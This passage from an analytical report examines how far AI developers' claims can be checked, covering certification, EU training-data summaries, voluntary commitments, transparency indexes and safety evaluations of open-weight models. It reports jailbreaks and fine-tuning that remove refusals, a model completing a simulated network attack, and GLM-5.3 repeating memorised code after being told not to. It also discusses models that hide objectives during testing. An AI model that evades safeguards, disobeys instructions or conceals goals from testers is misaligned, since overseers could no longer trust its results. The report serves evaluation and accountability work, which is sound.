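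Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that helped fund the research. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor officials can choose them. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines and in places still refer to audits that a project's owner assigns.

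### What PIP's certifier did not inspect

A certifier can report honestly on everything it looked at and still miss a fraud if it inspected procedures and not the product. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants that surgeons gave to hundreds of thousands of women. EU law required an outside certifier, so PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which certified PIP's quality system (its procedures for designing, making and checking implants) and examined the design file. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in that file.

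TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never had the implants inspected and never looked at the company's business records. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence before the visits. A French court convicted him of fraud in 2013.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers of this kind had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left it to national law to decide when a certifier owes patients compensation.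 Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other patients.

EU rules at the time allowed a certifier to do its job without ever opening a breast implant from the production line, though most patients would have assumed that a certificate meant someone had examined the implants. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires certifiers to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products.

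### ISO/IEC 42001 and a set of weights

The best-known certificate in AI also covers an organisation's procedures. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023 by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its structure is much like that of ISO 14001, except that the organisation assesses the risks of its AI systems and their impact on people. The organisation also goes through a list of suggested controls, such as recording where data came from, and must justify leaving any out. The standard doesn't set a maximum rate of harmful answers or a minimum quality for training data.

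ISO writes standards but leaves certification to private certification bodies, some of which also certify factories and medical devices. Their auditors examine documents, interview staff and check a sample of records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, can accredit the certifier. The body assesses whether the certifier is competent and impartial, using a general international standard for certifiers and another, ISO/IEC 42006, for those that audit AI management systems. Accreditation is voluntary in many countries, so unaccredited firms can also issue certificates, which may look just as official.

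The developer chooses and pays the certifier, just as plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors under the old rules. Accreditation provides some protection, because the accreditation body observes some audits and can withdraw its approval. But unlike the engineers who did the back-checks, the accreditation body doesn't routinely repeat a certifier's work to check the findings.

Suppose a developer receives a certificate in March for "the development of language models" at its Zurich office. It trains a new model over the summer and publishes the weights in October. The certificate is still valid, but the auditors finished their visit before the model existed. They may have confirmed that the developer has a procedure for recording where its data came from, but they would not have searched the data for pages from websites that had blocked crawlers, or counted how often the model refuses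 dangerous requests. The weights could also have come from another office that the certificate doesn't cover.

This makes the phrase "ISO 42001 certified model" misleading on a model card. The certificate names an organisation, a scope and a period of validity. It doesn't contain hashes of any weight files, so a reader can't use it to link a particular download to anything the auditors examined. International rules forbid certifiers to let clients use the certification mark on a product, or in any way that suggests the product itself conforms. A developer with a certificate may say that its management system is certified, as long as it names the certifier and the standard.

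An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act. The Act's presumption of conformity applies only to harmonised standards, and an international standard doesn't become harmonised by being widely used.

The certificate is still some evidence about the developer. An organisation that keeps no records would find it harder to get one from a competent certifier, so the certificate should raise a reader's estimate of how well the developer documents its work. By Lyon and Maxwell's reasoning, good records should also give the developer less reason to hide bad news. How much the estimate should rise depends on details that a badge leaves out. A reader can check whether the certifier is in the accreditation body's register, whether the scope includes the team that made the model, and how the date of the last audit compares with the date of the weights.

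## What checks of AI developers' claims have found

Researchers have checked several kinds of claims by AI developers, nearly always by reading what the developers had published. Much of this work concerns the public summary of training content, which the AI Act requires even from open-source providers that are exempt from some of its other requirements.

### Grading the first training summaries

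Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these public summaries of training content in January 2026, five months after the duty took effect. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. A wider search found four, for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the first Apertus, the Polish model Bielik from the open collaboration SpeakLeash, and Bria 3.2, whose developer trains only on licensed data. They also graded a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4, laid out much like the official template.

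Their method splits the template into 242 small questions, called metrics. The field for the provider's name and contact details, for instance, became two metrics. The scoring then went as follows:

1. An evaluator gave each metric 1 if the information was sufficient, 0.5 if it was partly sufficient and 0 if it was missing or inadequate.
2. Each score was multiplied by a weight, so that details of data sources counted for more than generic or optional information.
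3. The evaluators averaged the results for each part of the document. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness made up a transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension made up a usefulness score.
4. They converted the totals into letter grades from A+ to F.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
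| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft left out whole parts of the template for Phi-4. It responded to a question about whether it had trained on public data by claiming compliance, writing that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which doesn't answer the question.

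The poor grades don't show that Microsoft broke the law, though. It first released Phi-4 in December 2024, so it has until August 2027 to publish a summary, and it never labelled this file as one. For models released that early, the European Commission's *General FAQ* also lets providers omit information they can't recover with reasonable effort, as long as they explain the gaps.

Small differences between grades mean little because the published overall scores don't match the method Blankvoort and colleagues describe, which is to average the section scores. Averaging the sections gives SmolLM3 about 70% for usefulness and Bielik about 83%, which reverses their published order. The published totals may instead weight the questions across the whole document. The gap between Phi-4 and the other four is far too large for this discrepancy to matter.

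### What the grades measure

The grades measure how well a provider filled in a form. Blankvoort and colleagues define "correctness" as information that is accurate, validated and reliable, but their procedure has no step for comparing a summary with the training data. Nobody appears to have made that comparison for any summary. The comparison should be possible for a fully open model such as Apertus, but for most of the other models it would require the developer's cooperation.

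A provider that states it used no customer data can leave the follow-up questions blank without losing marks, because they no longer apply. Four of the five documents scored 100% for transparency on user data, and a false answer could have earned the same score. SpeakLeash reported crawled data for Bielik and then lost marks for how it described them. Bria AI's good grades partly reflect how little the template requires about licensed data.

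The summary for Apertus 1.5 has since received a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, although it lists an audio collection that seems to conflict with the project's own policy on share-alike licences.

In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz wrote that the four better summaries "clearly meet the AI Act's bar". This goes too far, because a well-presented summary with false contents would not meet it. Low grades are somewhat firmer evidence, since anyone can confirm that a required list is missing. But the evaluators also counted optional fields as mandatory, to reward providers who went beyond the minimum, so a low grade doesn't necessarily mean a breach.

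Even a truthful summary has limited value. The template accepts broad ranges for dataset size, as the digital-policy group Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a list of contents leaves out the practices and reasoning that shaped a dataset. A rightholder may learn that a developer used web pages but not why it kept some and discarded others.

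### After enforcement began

Blankvoort and Pandit's research group, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, published a follow-up five days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) covered 39 summaries and gave grades for 38 of them. The typical grade was a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. It also reported that about 20 models seemed to need a summary but had none.

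Many of the faults were omissions. Most providers named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. No provider listed the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. Some companies, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers, and website owners need those names to block them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did.

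The lab concluded that most providers were ticking boxes to get around their actual obligations. The omissions support the claim that providers were ticking boxes. It is harder to establish that they did so to avoid their obligations, because a cautious legal department could easily produce the same vague form as a company with something to hide.

In August the AI Accountability Lab found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* also listed summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. The total had risen to 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and the list of missing summaries had grown to 46 models. That list includes OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and four models from IBM's open-weight Granite family, even though IBM signed the Code of Practice. The lab calls the list preliminary, and some of the missing summaries probably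 exist, because summaries are hard to find. The lab's lists don't include Large 4, Ergo or any of Moonshot's Kimi models.

The best-graded providers were also the most willing to discuss their grades. The Apertus developers accepted the faults that Blankvoort and colleagues pointed out and promised to take them into account next time. Hugging Face argued for different readings of parts of the template, and the AI Accountability Lab's *Updates from Providers!* (2026) reports that the researchers took these into account when they revised their method. The next Apertus summary, for version 1.5, nevertheless got a B+ for transparency, down from an A. The lower grade doesn't show that the team ignored the criticism, because version 1.5 also covers images and audio, which makes the form harder to fill in.

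The larger companies have said little in public. Blankvoort and colleagues recount that in January Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv they were still working out what the rules required, and Mistral did not reply. The same month, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the European Commission doubted whether leading companies were complying. In August the Commission demanded information from more than 30 AI companies, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the demands covered copyright as well as security.

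### Was early publication a signal?

Between August 2025 and August 2026, providers of new models had to publish a summary of their training data, but the AI Office couldn't punish them for withholding it. Publishing was close to voluntary, and it was riskier for a developer with pirated books in its data, so it might have worked as a signal in Spence's sense. Once fines became possible, every provider risked one by not publishing, so publication should have become less informative.

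Four of the five documents from January earned at least a B for transparency, compared with 11 of the 59 the lab had graded since.

But five early documents are too few to support a trend. If one more of them had done badly, the early share would have fallen from 80% to 60%. The later group also covers fewer companies than its size suggests, because a few large ones account for much of it. Anthropic alone has eight graded entries. Of the 28 providers, 11 have earned a B or better on at least one summary.

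The type of organisation explains the grades better than the date. Two comparisons help to separate them:

- **Smaller developers whose summaries turned up later did as well as the first ones.** Pleias, OpenLLM France, Domyn, Aleph Alpha and Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs were all absent from the January results, and all have since earned a B+ or better for transparency.
- **Large companies that published before enforcement did badly.** Maynard, in *EU AI Act Training Transparency*, counted summaries from seven providers in July 2026, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. None of the models he listed for those four has a transparency grade above C+.

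Small open projects have fewer trade secrets to protect, and many document their data because openness is their purpose. Large companies have more reason to withhold details because they have competitors and, in several cases, face lawsuits over training data. Nvidia is a partial exception, with a B for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models. A reader who knows what kind of organisation made a model therefore learns little more from the date of its summary.

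These grades can't settle the signalling question because they don't measure the hidden quality at issue, whether the developer handled its data lawfully. A proper test would search the training data of early and late publishers for pages whose owners had opted out.

### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety to the US government. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence that each company had met them.

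The researchers accepted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two of them scored every indicator independently, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Independent scoring tests a scoring system better than the method used for the training summaries, in which the second evaluator checked the first one's work and the two recorded no disagreements.

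The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
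| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The top score is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks by default. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

Wang and colleagues report an average score of 22.9% for protecting model weights in their results, but 17% in their abstract. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which has 100% in the detailed scores, although the introduction lists it among the companies that scored zero. Weight security has the lowest average either way. The promise to reward outside reports of weaknesses averaged 34.4%, with eight companies at zero.

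A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. The scores could be too low, because only one of the eight commitments was to disclose anything publicly, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. They could also be too high, because companies got credit for any constructive step, even alongside contradictory behaviour.

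The most direct check of self-declared compliance compared these findings with the companies' claims. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information because it had published details of its models' capabilities and limits, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public documents. Salesforce cited its scheme for rewarding people who report security flaws, without specifying that the scheme covered its AI systems. Both companies described something real but interpreted the commitment broadly so that it would count, which the commitment's loose wording made easy.

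The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI companies, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The first seven signatories outscored the eight that signed two months later, by 69% to 45%. So the largest companies did best here, though they were among the worst on training summaries. They have staff to write the safety reports and policies that earn points on these indicators, but they have more to lose by describing their data.

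All sixteen companies had signed, so there was no comparison group like the non-members in King and Lenox's study of chemical plants. OpenAI might have done everything on the list even if it had not signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report what they changed because of a commitment, which would at least give outsiders something to examine.

### Promising to guard weights that anyone can download

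The commitment on weights covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights. For an open-weight model, this means only the weights between training and publication, and any versions the developer decides not to release. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice makes the same distinction.

Security still matters before release, when a thief could take a model that the developer has not finished testing or has judged too dangerous to publish. Theft is no longer a concern after release, because anyone can download the model.

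Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, which all publish weights, scored zero on all three indicators for weight security. These four companies may have guarded unreleased models well without describing how, or thought the commitment hardly applied to them. Adobe and Apple also scored zero, so publishing weights can't be the only explanation. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking the same things of companies in very different businesses, and suggest tailoring commitments to each company's role.

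A statement such as "we protect our model weights" on an open-weight model's card may be true but useless to someone downloading the model. It would be informative only if it specified when and how the developer protected the weights, and even then it would concern the developer's past conduct, not the safety of the published file.

The commitment to reward outside reports suits open-weight models better. Outsiders can look for weaknesses in a downloaded model without permission, but they still need a place to report what they find and a reason to do so.

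### Open and closed developers on the same scale

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have scored major developers on 100 indicators of transparency, from training data to the effects of a model's use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, covers 13 companies. The average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier. Changes to the test may explain part of the drop, since the Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) mentions new indicators and stricter standards for several old ones.

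Developers that publish their models' weights did not reliably score high. IBM, which the index scored on its open-weight Granite 3.3, came first with 95 points, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* calls DeepSeek and Meta, which also publish weights, "quite opaque". Ten companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba as well as closed developers such as Anthropic, disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact. Mistral was also among the ten, but the index scored it on Medium 3, a closed model, so the result doesn't show what Mistral discloses about its open models.

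According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of the companies wrote their own transparency reports for the index, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six. Like the grades for training summaries, the index scores depend on how much a company discloses, whether or not the disclosures are true. The scores and grades also don't predict each other very well. IBM has the highest score on the index, yet four of its models are on the AI Accountability Lab's list of missing summaries. A company can evidently publish a lot about a model and still not produce, or at least not display, the summary that the law requires.

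*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found that signatories of the Code of Practice documented their models only slightly better overall than other developers. It compared the documentation of 39 models, 18 of them from signatories, and signatories averaged 27.6 points against 26.3 for the others. Signatories did better on documenting use and deployment (63% against 47%) but worse on training data (45% against 51%). The paper suggests that this is because the non-signatories released more open-weight models, which need more documentation to be usable. The comparison gives no reason to expect better disclosure about training data from a signatory, but because of this difference in releases, it doesn't show that signing makes a company more secretive.

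### "Open source" claims that fell short

When developers of open-weight models claim that a model is open source, outsiders can check the claim almost completely. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who launched the European Open Source AI Index, treat openness as a matter of degree. They record 15 features of each model under three headings: availability, documentation and access. Most of the checking consists of seeing whether a file is there.

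Teuken is a German-led model with seven billion parameters, trained in the EU's 24 official languages. Fraunhofer IAIS, the research institute behind it, offered the model "free of charge as open source" in *OpenGPT-X*. Blankvoort and Jitsev (2025) concluded in *Open Source AI 'Made in Germany' falls short of own claims* that the model was less open than its developers claimed.

The European Open Source AI Index's *Teuken* reports that the model's developers said their main training data came from Common Crawl but didn't publish the filtered version they used. The index would also have accepted a complete and lasting recipe for recreating that version. Without either, outsiders know roughly where the text came from but can't check what the developers removed. The developers did list all the datasets for the later training that turned Teuken into an assistant.

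Whether this makes Fraunhofer's claim false depends on what "open source" means for a model. Anyone could download Teuken, and the index records a standard Apache 2.0 licence. The claim holds if open source covers only the code and weights, but fails if it also covers the training data. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld acknowledge that people disagree about the definition, and they ask which parts of a model are open instead of arguing over the label.

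On that measure, Teuken ranked in roughly the top fifth of the models in the index in August 2026, well above Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. Its developers overstated their openness but were still more open than most. A failed claim shows only that the wording was too strong. To judge how open a model is, readers have to compare it with others.

Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss email company Proton, is a much clearer failure. Proton called it open source, but in August 2025 the European Open Source AI Index found that nothing about it was open and ranked it below every other model it had assessed. Developers have used "open source" for models released with their data, code and weights, for models released with weights alone, and for one released with none of these. Readers can check at least this claim themselves by looking for the files.

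## Whether a safety claim stays true after the weights are released

Once a model's weights are published, outsiders can test the developer's claims about its behaviour without asking permission. But they can also change the model, so a claim that was true at release may not describe the version somebody is running a month later.

### Tests that need no permission

The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it within weeks. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, so Z.ai couldn't see the questions or substitute a better-behaved version.

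CAISI ran a compressed version of the model, which appears to be the version Z.ai serves to its customers. To rule out errors in its set-up, CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, one in science and one in mathematics. Small choices still affected scores, which were 5–10% lower on the mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI used that prompt for the mathematics results it reported.

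Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-source model on standard coding tests, and that its capability was roughly between those of Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI largely accepted the open-source ranking but disputed the comparison with Claude, because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test that CAISI had written.

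| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Fixing reported bugs in real software (public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Building exploits for known browser flaws (public) | 21.4 | No result | 38.1 | 40.7 |

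GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.8 on the public science questions but trails it by 19 points on the private software test. The public questions may have leaked into the training data, but the private test may also be harder or suit GLM-5.2 less well. The claim that GLM-5.2 is the strongest open model is also less certain than CAISI's verdict suggests. Its scores on both software tests are too close to DeepSeek V4 Pro's to separate the two models, so the verdict depends on counting cyberattack tasks as coding.

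Z.ai published no results on safeguards, so CAISI's were new information. CAISI sent 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks to GLM-5.2. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks (tricks for getting round refusals). It refused none of ten further tasks that involved building a working exploit over many steps, without an openly malicious purpose. SaferAI, a non-profit, reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Honest testers could therefore report that GLM-5.2 refuses most dangerous requests or none of them, depending on which requests they chose.

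Mistral advertises that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests in its own comparison, where Moonshot's Kimi K3 refused 94%. But when CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 together, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack simulated networks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the model might not be able to break into a well-run company. Still, the result shows that a model can refuse 94% of the prompts in one set of tests and carry out an attack in another. Large 4's refusal rate is therefore an equally weak guide to how it would respond to a long technical task.

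The two institutes published that assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They could test only a hosted version, which limited the tests they could run. Anyone who applies the results to the downloaded weights assumes that Moonshot released the same model the institutes tested. This is probably true here, but Large 4 changed between its preview and its release.

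### How far to trust a government tester

CAISI is part of NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, which wants American AI companies to succeed. When NIST announced an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, it quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that the report made clear "that American AI dominates".

The design of the GLM-5.2 comparison also helped the American models. CAISI turned off their separate filters when it measured capability and turned them on when it measured safeguards, which raised their scores both times. GLM-5.2 had no added filters in either test. Each choice is defensible, because CAISI wanted to measure the most each model could do and then how well it resisted misuse in the form people would actually use. But the safeguard results compare American products, filters included, with GLM-5.2's weights alone, and CAISI warned that Z.ai's hosted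 service might behave differently.

With an open-weight model, a sceptic can repeat at least part of the evaluation. The exploit test is public, though CAISI's safeguard questions and software test are not. UK AISI separately found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. CAISI also compared GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities with those of Opus 4.6, and the agreement between the two agencies is a better reason to trust the result than either agency's reputation.

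Developers can make it easier to repeat such tests by publishing their settings. The model card for Z.ai's next model, *GLM-5.3*, describes an exploit test with 869 tasks, the software through which the models worked, and time limits of two and six hours, adjusted for each model's speed. These details are far more useful to a checker than a percentage alone. Z.ai ran the test only once, though, so a slightly different score in a rerun wouldn't prove that the published one was wrong.

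### COMPL-AI's attempt to measure compliance

Guldimann and colleagues tried to turn the AI Act into a set of tests in *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a project by ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. They derived 18 technical requirements from six broad principles behind the Act, such as fairness and technical robustness. To measure these requirements, they chose 27 benchmarks and ran them on 12 models. Anyone could run the same suite on an open-weight model and get a score for each requirement.

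A developer cannot prove compliance with the Act by citing a benchmark score, however accurate, because no benchmark can detect a missing copyright policy. The Code of Practice now translates the Act's duties into concrete steps, and it has no common pass mark.

### Safeguards that stay on the developer's servers

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Baptista and Chen reported that it had added several layers of protection, including:

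- systems that screen risky requests
- monitoring of the model's work
- training that teaches the model to reject malicious tasks.

Only the effects of training are part of the weights. Screening and monitoring usually run as separate software, which a downloader can leave out. The claim "GLM-5.3 has several layers of protection" could therefore be true of Z.ai's service while a downloaded copy has only the protection from training.

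The remaining safeguards look weak. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran the officially released weights through 13 simulated cyberattack scenarios. The model refused nothing and completed three scenarios at least once. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic benefits from this comparison because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. However, Irregular's result also suggests that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak, and anyone with the hardware can test both findings.

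The two-week delay may still have been worthwhile. It gave Z.ai time to improve the training, whose effects are included in the downloaded weights, and it was apparently the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. But safety figures measured on the weights and filters together don't apply to the weights alone, so a buyer who plans to run the model in-house should ask which of the two the developer tested.

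### Further training and copied model cards

Even a safety figure for the weights alone applies only until someone changes them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reviews experiments in which a small amount of further training removed a model's safeguards at very low cost. It also cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that current techniques for making safeguards tamper-resistant are inadequate. Further training can also weaken safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues (2024), whose experiments Gomes cites, found that even training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals somewhat.

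Gomes uses this evidence to argue against restricting open weights. He points out that customers can weaken closed models in the same way if the developer lets them train those models further. He is right that the problem isn't unique to open weights, but the developer of a closed model can inspect the customer's data, test the result and withdraw access. Mistral can't do any of this for a copy of Large 4 on somebody else's server.

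CAISI didn't test any version of GLM-5.2 with its safeguards removed, and its report sensibly describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A developer that publishes a refusal rate for open weights could add the same caveat.

Model cards add to the problem because people can copy them as easily as weights. Suppose a small firm trains Large 4 further on its customer emails, compresses the result and uploads it under a new name with Mistral's model card. The card still lists a 96.6% refusal rate for malicious cyber requests. Mistral measured that figure honestly, and the firm may not have thought about it, but nobody has tested the new file. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes, and many were altered versions of other models, so nobody can check every card by hand.

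Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. Gomes observes that removing safeguards takes too little computing power to count as significant. The original developer has no duty to test the modified version, and the person who modified it may have no duty to document it under the EU AI Act's rules for models.

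Claims about what the developers did are much more likely to stay true after a model is modified than claims about how it behaves. If the Apertus developers removed every page from a certain website before training, that remains true after somebody else alters the model. But that person may have added pages from the same website, so the claim covers only the original developers' share of the training. Altering a model can make claims about its behaviour false, so whoever publishes the altered version needs to test it again before repeating them.

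### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can also alter the model before release and report the results, as OpenAI did with its open-weight gpt-oss models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a proper risk assessment of open weights should include a reasonable range of the changes a malicious user could make.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the test. Instead of asking whether gpt-oss would refuse dangerous requests, they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They then compared these deliberately worsened versions with other models. The argument for release had two parts:

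1. OpenAI's safety policy treats a model as especially dangerous once it reaches a level the company calls "High". OpenAI's closed model o3 was below that level in both fields, and the worsened gpt-oss did worse than o3. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would stay below "High" even in the hands of a skilled attacker.
2. Other open-weight models already scored at or near gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Releasing it would therefore add little to what people could already download.

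OpenAI's claim that its own researchers couldn't push the model to the "High" level is much better than a refusal rate, because it allows for somebody removing the refusals. OpenAI also has more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so if the claim is true, a small group would probably have failed too, at least in 2025.

The claim still depends on how hard OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous. A better training method or better tools could produce a more dangerous model from the same weights in 2027. OpenAI also designed the test, ran it and judged the results, and the test covered only two kinds of danger. OpenAI kept the more dangerous versions it trained private, for good reason, so outsiders can repeat the general approach on the public weights but can't inspect the models behind the published scores.

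The second part of OpenAI's argument, the comparison with existing models, is reasonable evidence about a single release, but it can't show that the total level of risk is acceptable, because small increases add up. Suppose ten developers in a row each release a model that is 3% more capable in some dangerous field than the best one already available. Each can truthfully say that its model adds little, but the tenth model is about 34% more capable than the best one available before the first release. The first part of the argument, which used a fixed threshold, therefore matters more.

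### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the knowledge it refuses to share. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning such knowledge. They filtered text about certain biological dangers from the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models further on relevant text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods applied after the main training. The filtering caused no measurable loss in unrelated abilities.

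The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. A developer could therefore claim that its model lacks certain knowledge, but not that the model would be useless to someone who already has documents containing that knowledge. The tested models were also far smaller than Large 4, so the result may not apply to models that can work out more on their own.

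Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. A model trained without specialist texts on pathogens would probably still be useful to nearly everyone. The knowledge needed for cyberattacks seems harder to remove, because people who write and repair software need most of it too.

Outsiders can check a claim about filtering only in part. They can test the published model with questions and try to retrain it, which would show whether it seems to lack the knowledge. But they can't tell from the weights whether the gap comes from careful filtering or from a developer who never collected much biology text. They therefore can't confirm that the developer followed the process it described, though this matters little to someone concerned only with misuse.

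### Why passing a test cannot prove that nothing is hidden

Some safety claims can't be verified even when nobody has altered the weights. A developer might say that its model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues but doesn't reveal under testing. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioural tests can't establish this. If a model hides such an objective whenever it is tested, its answers look the same as those of a model without one.

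The reasoning is the same as for a compliance claim that everyone makes. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would pass the test as often as a model without one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass leaves the estimate at 10%. If the test would catch half of such models, a pass lowers the estimate to about 5%. How much a pass should lower the estimate depends on how well models can hide their objectives, which nobody knows.

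Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't check it reproducibly under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the step from the test result to the claim. A fragile claim can still be true. Mistral's statement that Large 4 has a clear lineage is fragile because outsiders don't have the records to check it. The claim "It passed a thousand tests, so it has no hidden objective" is fragile because passing tests is the wrong kind of evidence for that conclusion.

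They accept behavioural tests as sufficient evidence of limits on bias, of robustness against specified problems and of the presence of a capability, but not of the absence of hidden objectives or deception.

Even the presence of a capability can be harder to show than this suggests. In a separate evaluation, Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec reported that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. In further tests, Irregular told the model not to reproduce memorised code, but it repeatedly did so. The correct answers were therefore weaker evidence than they appeared that GLM-5.3 could find flaws in code it had never seen.

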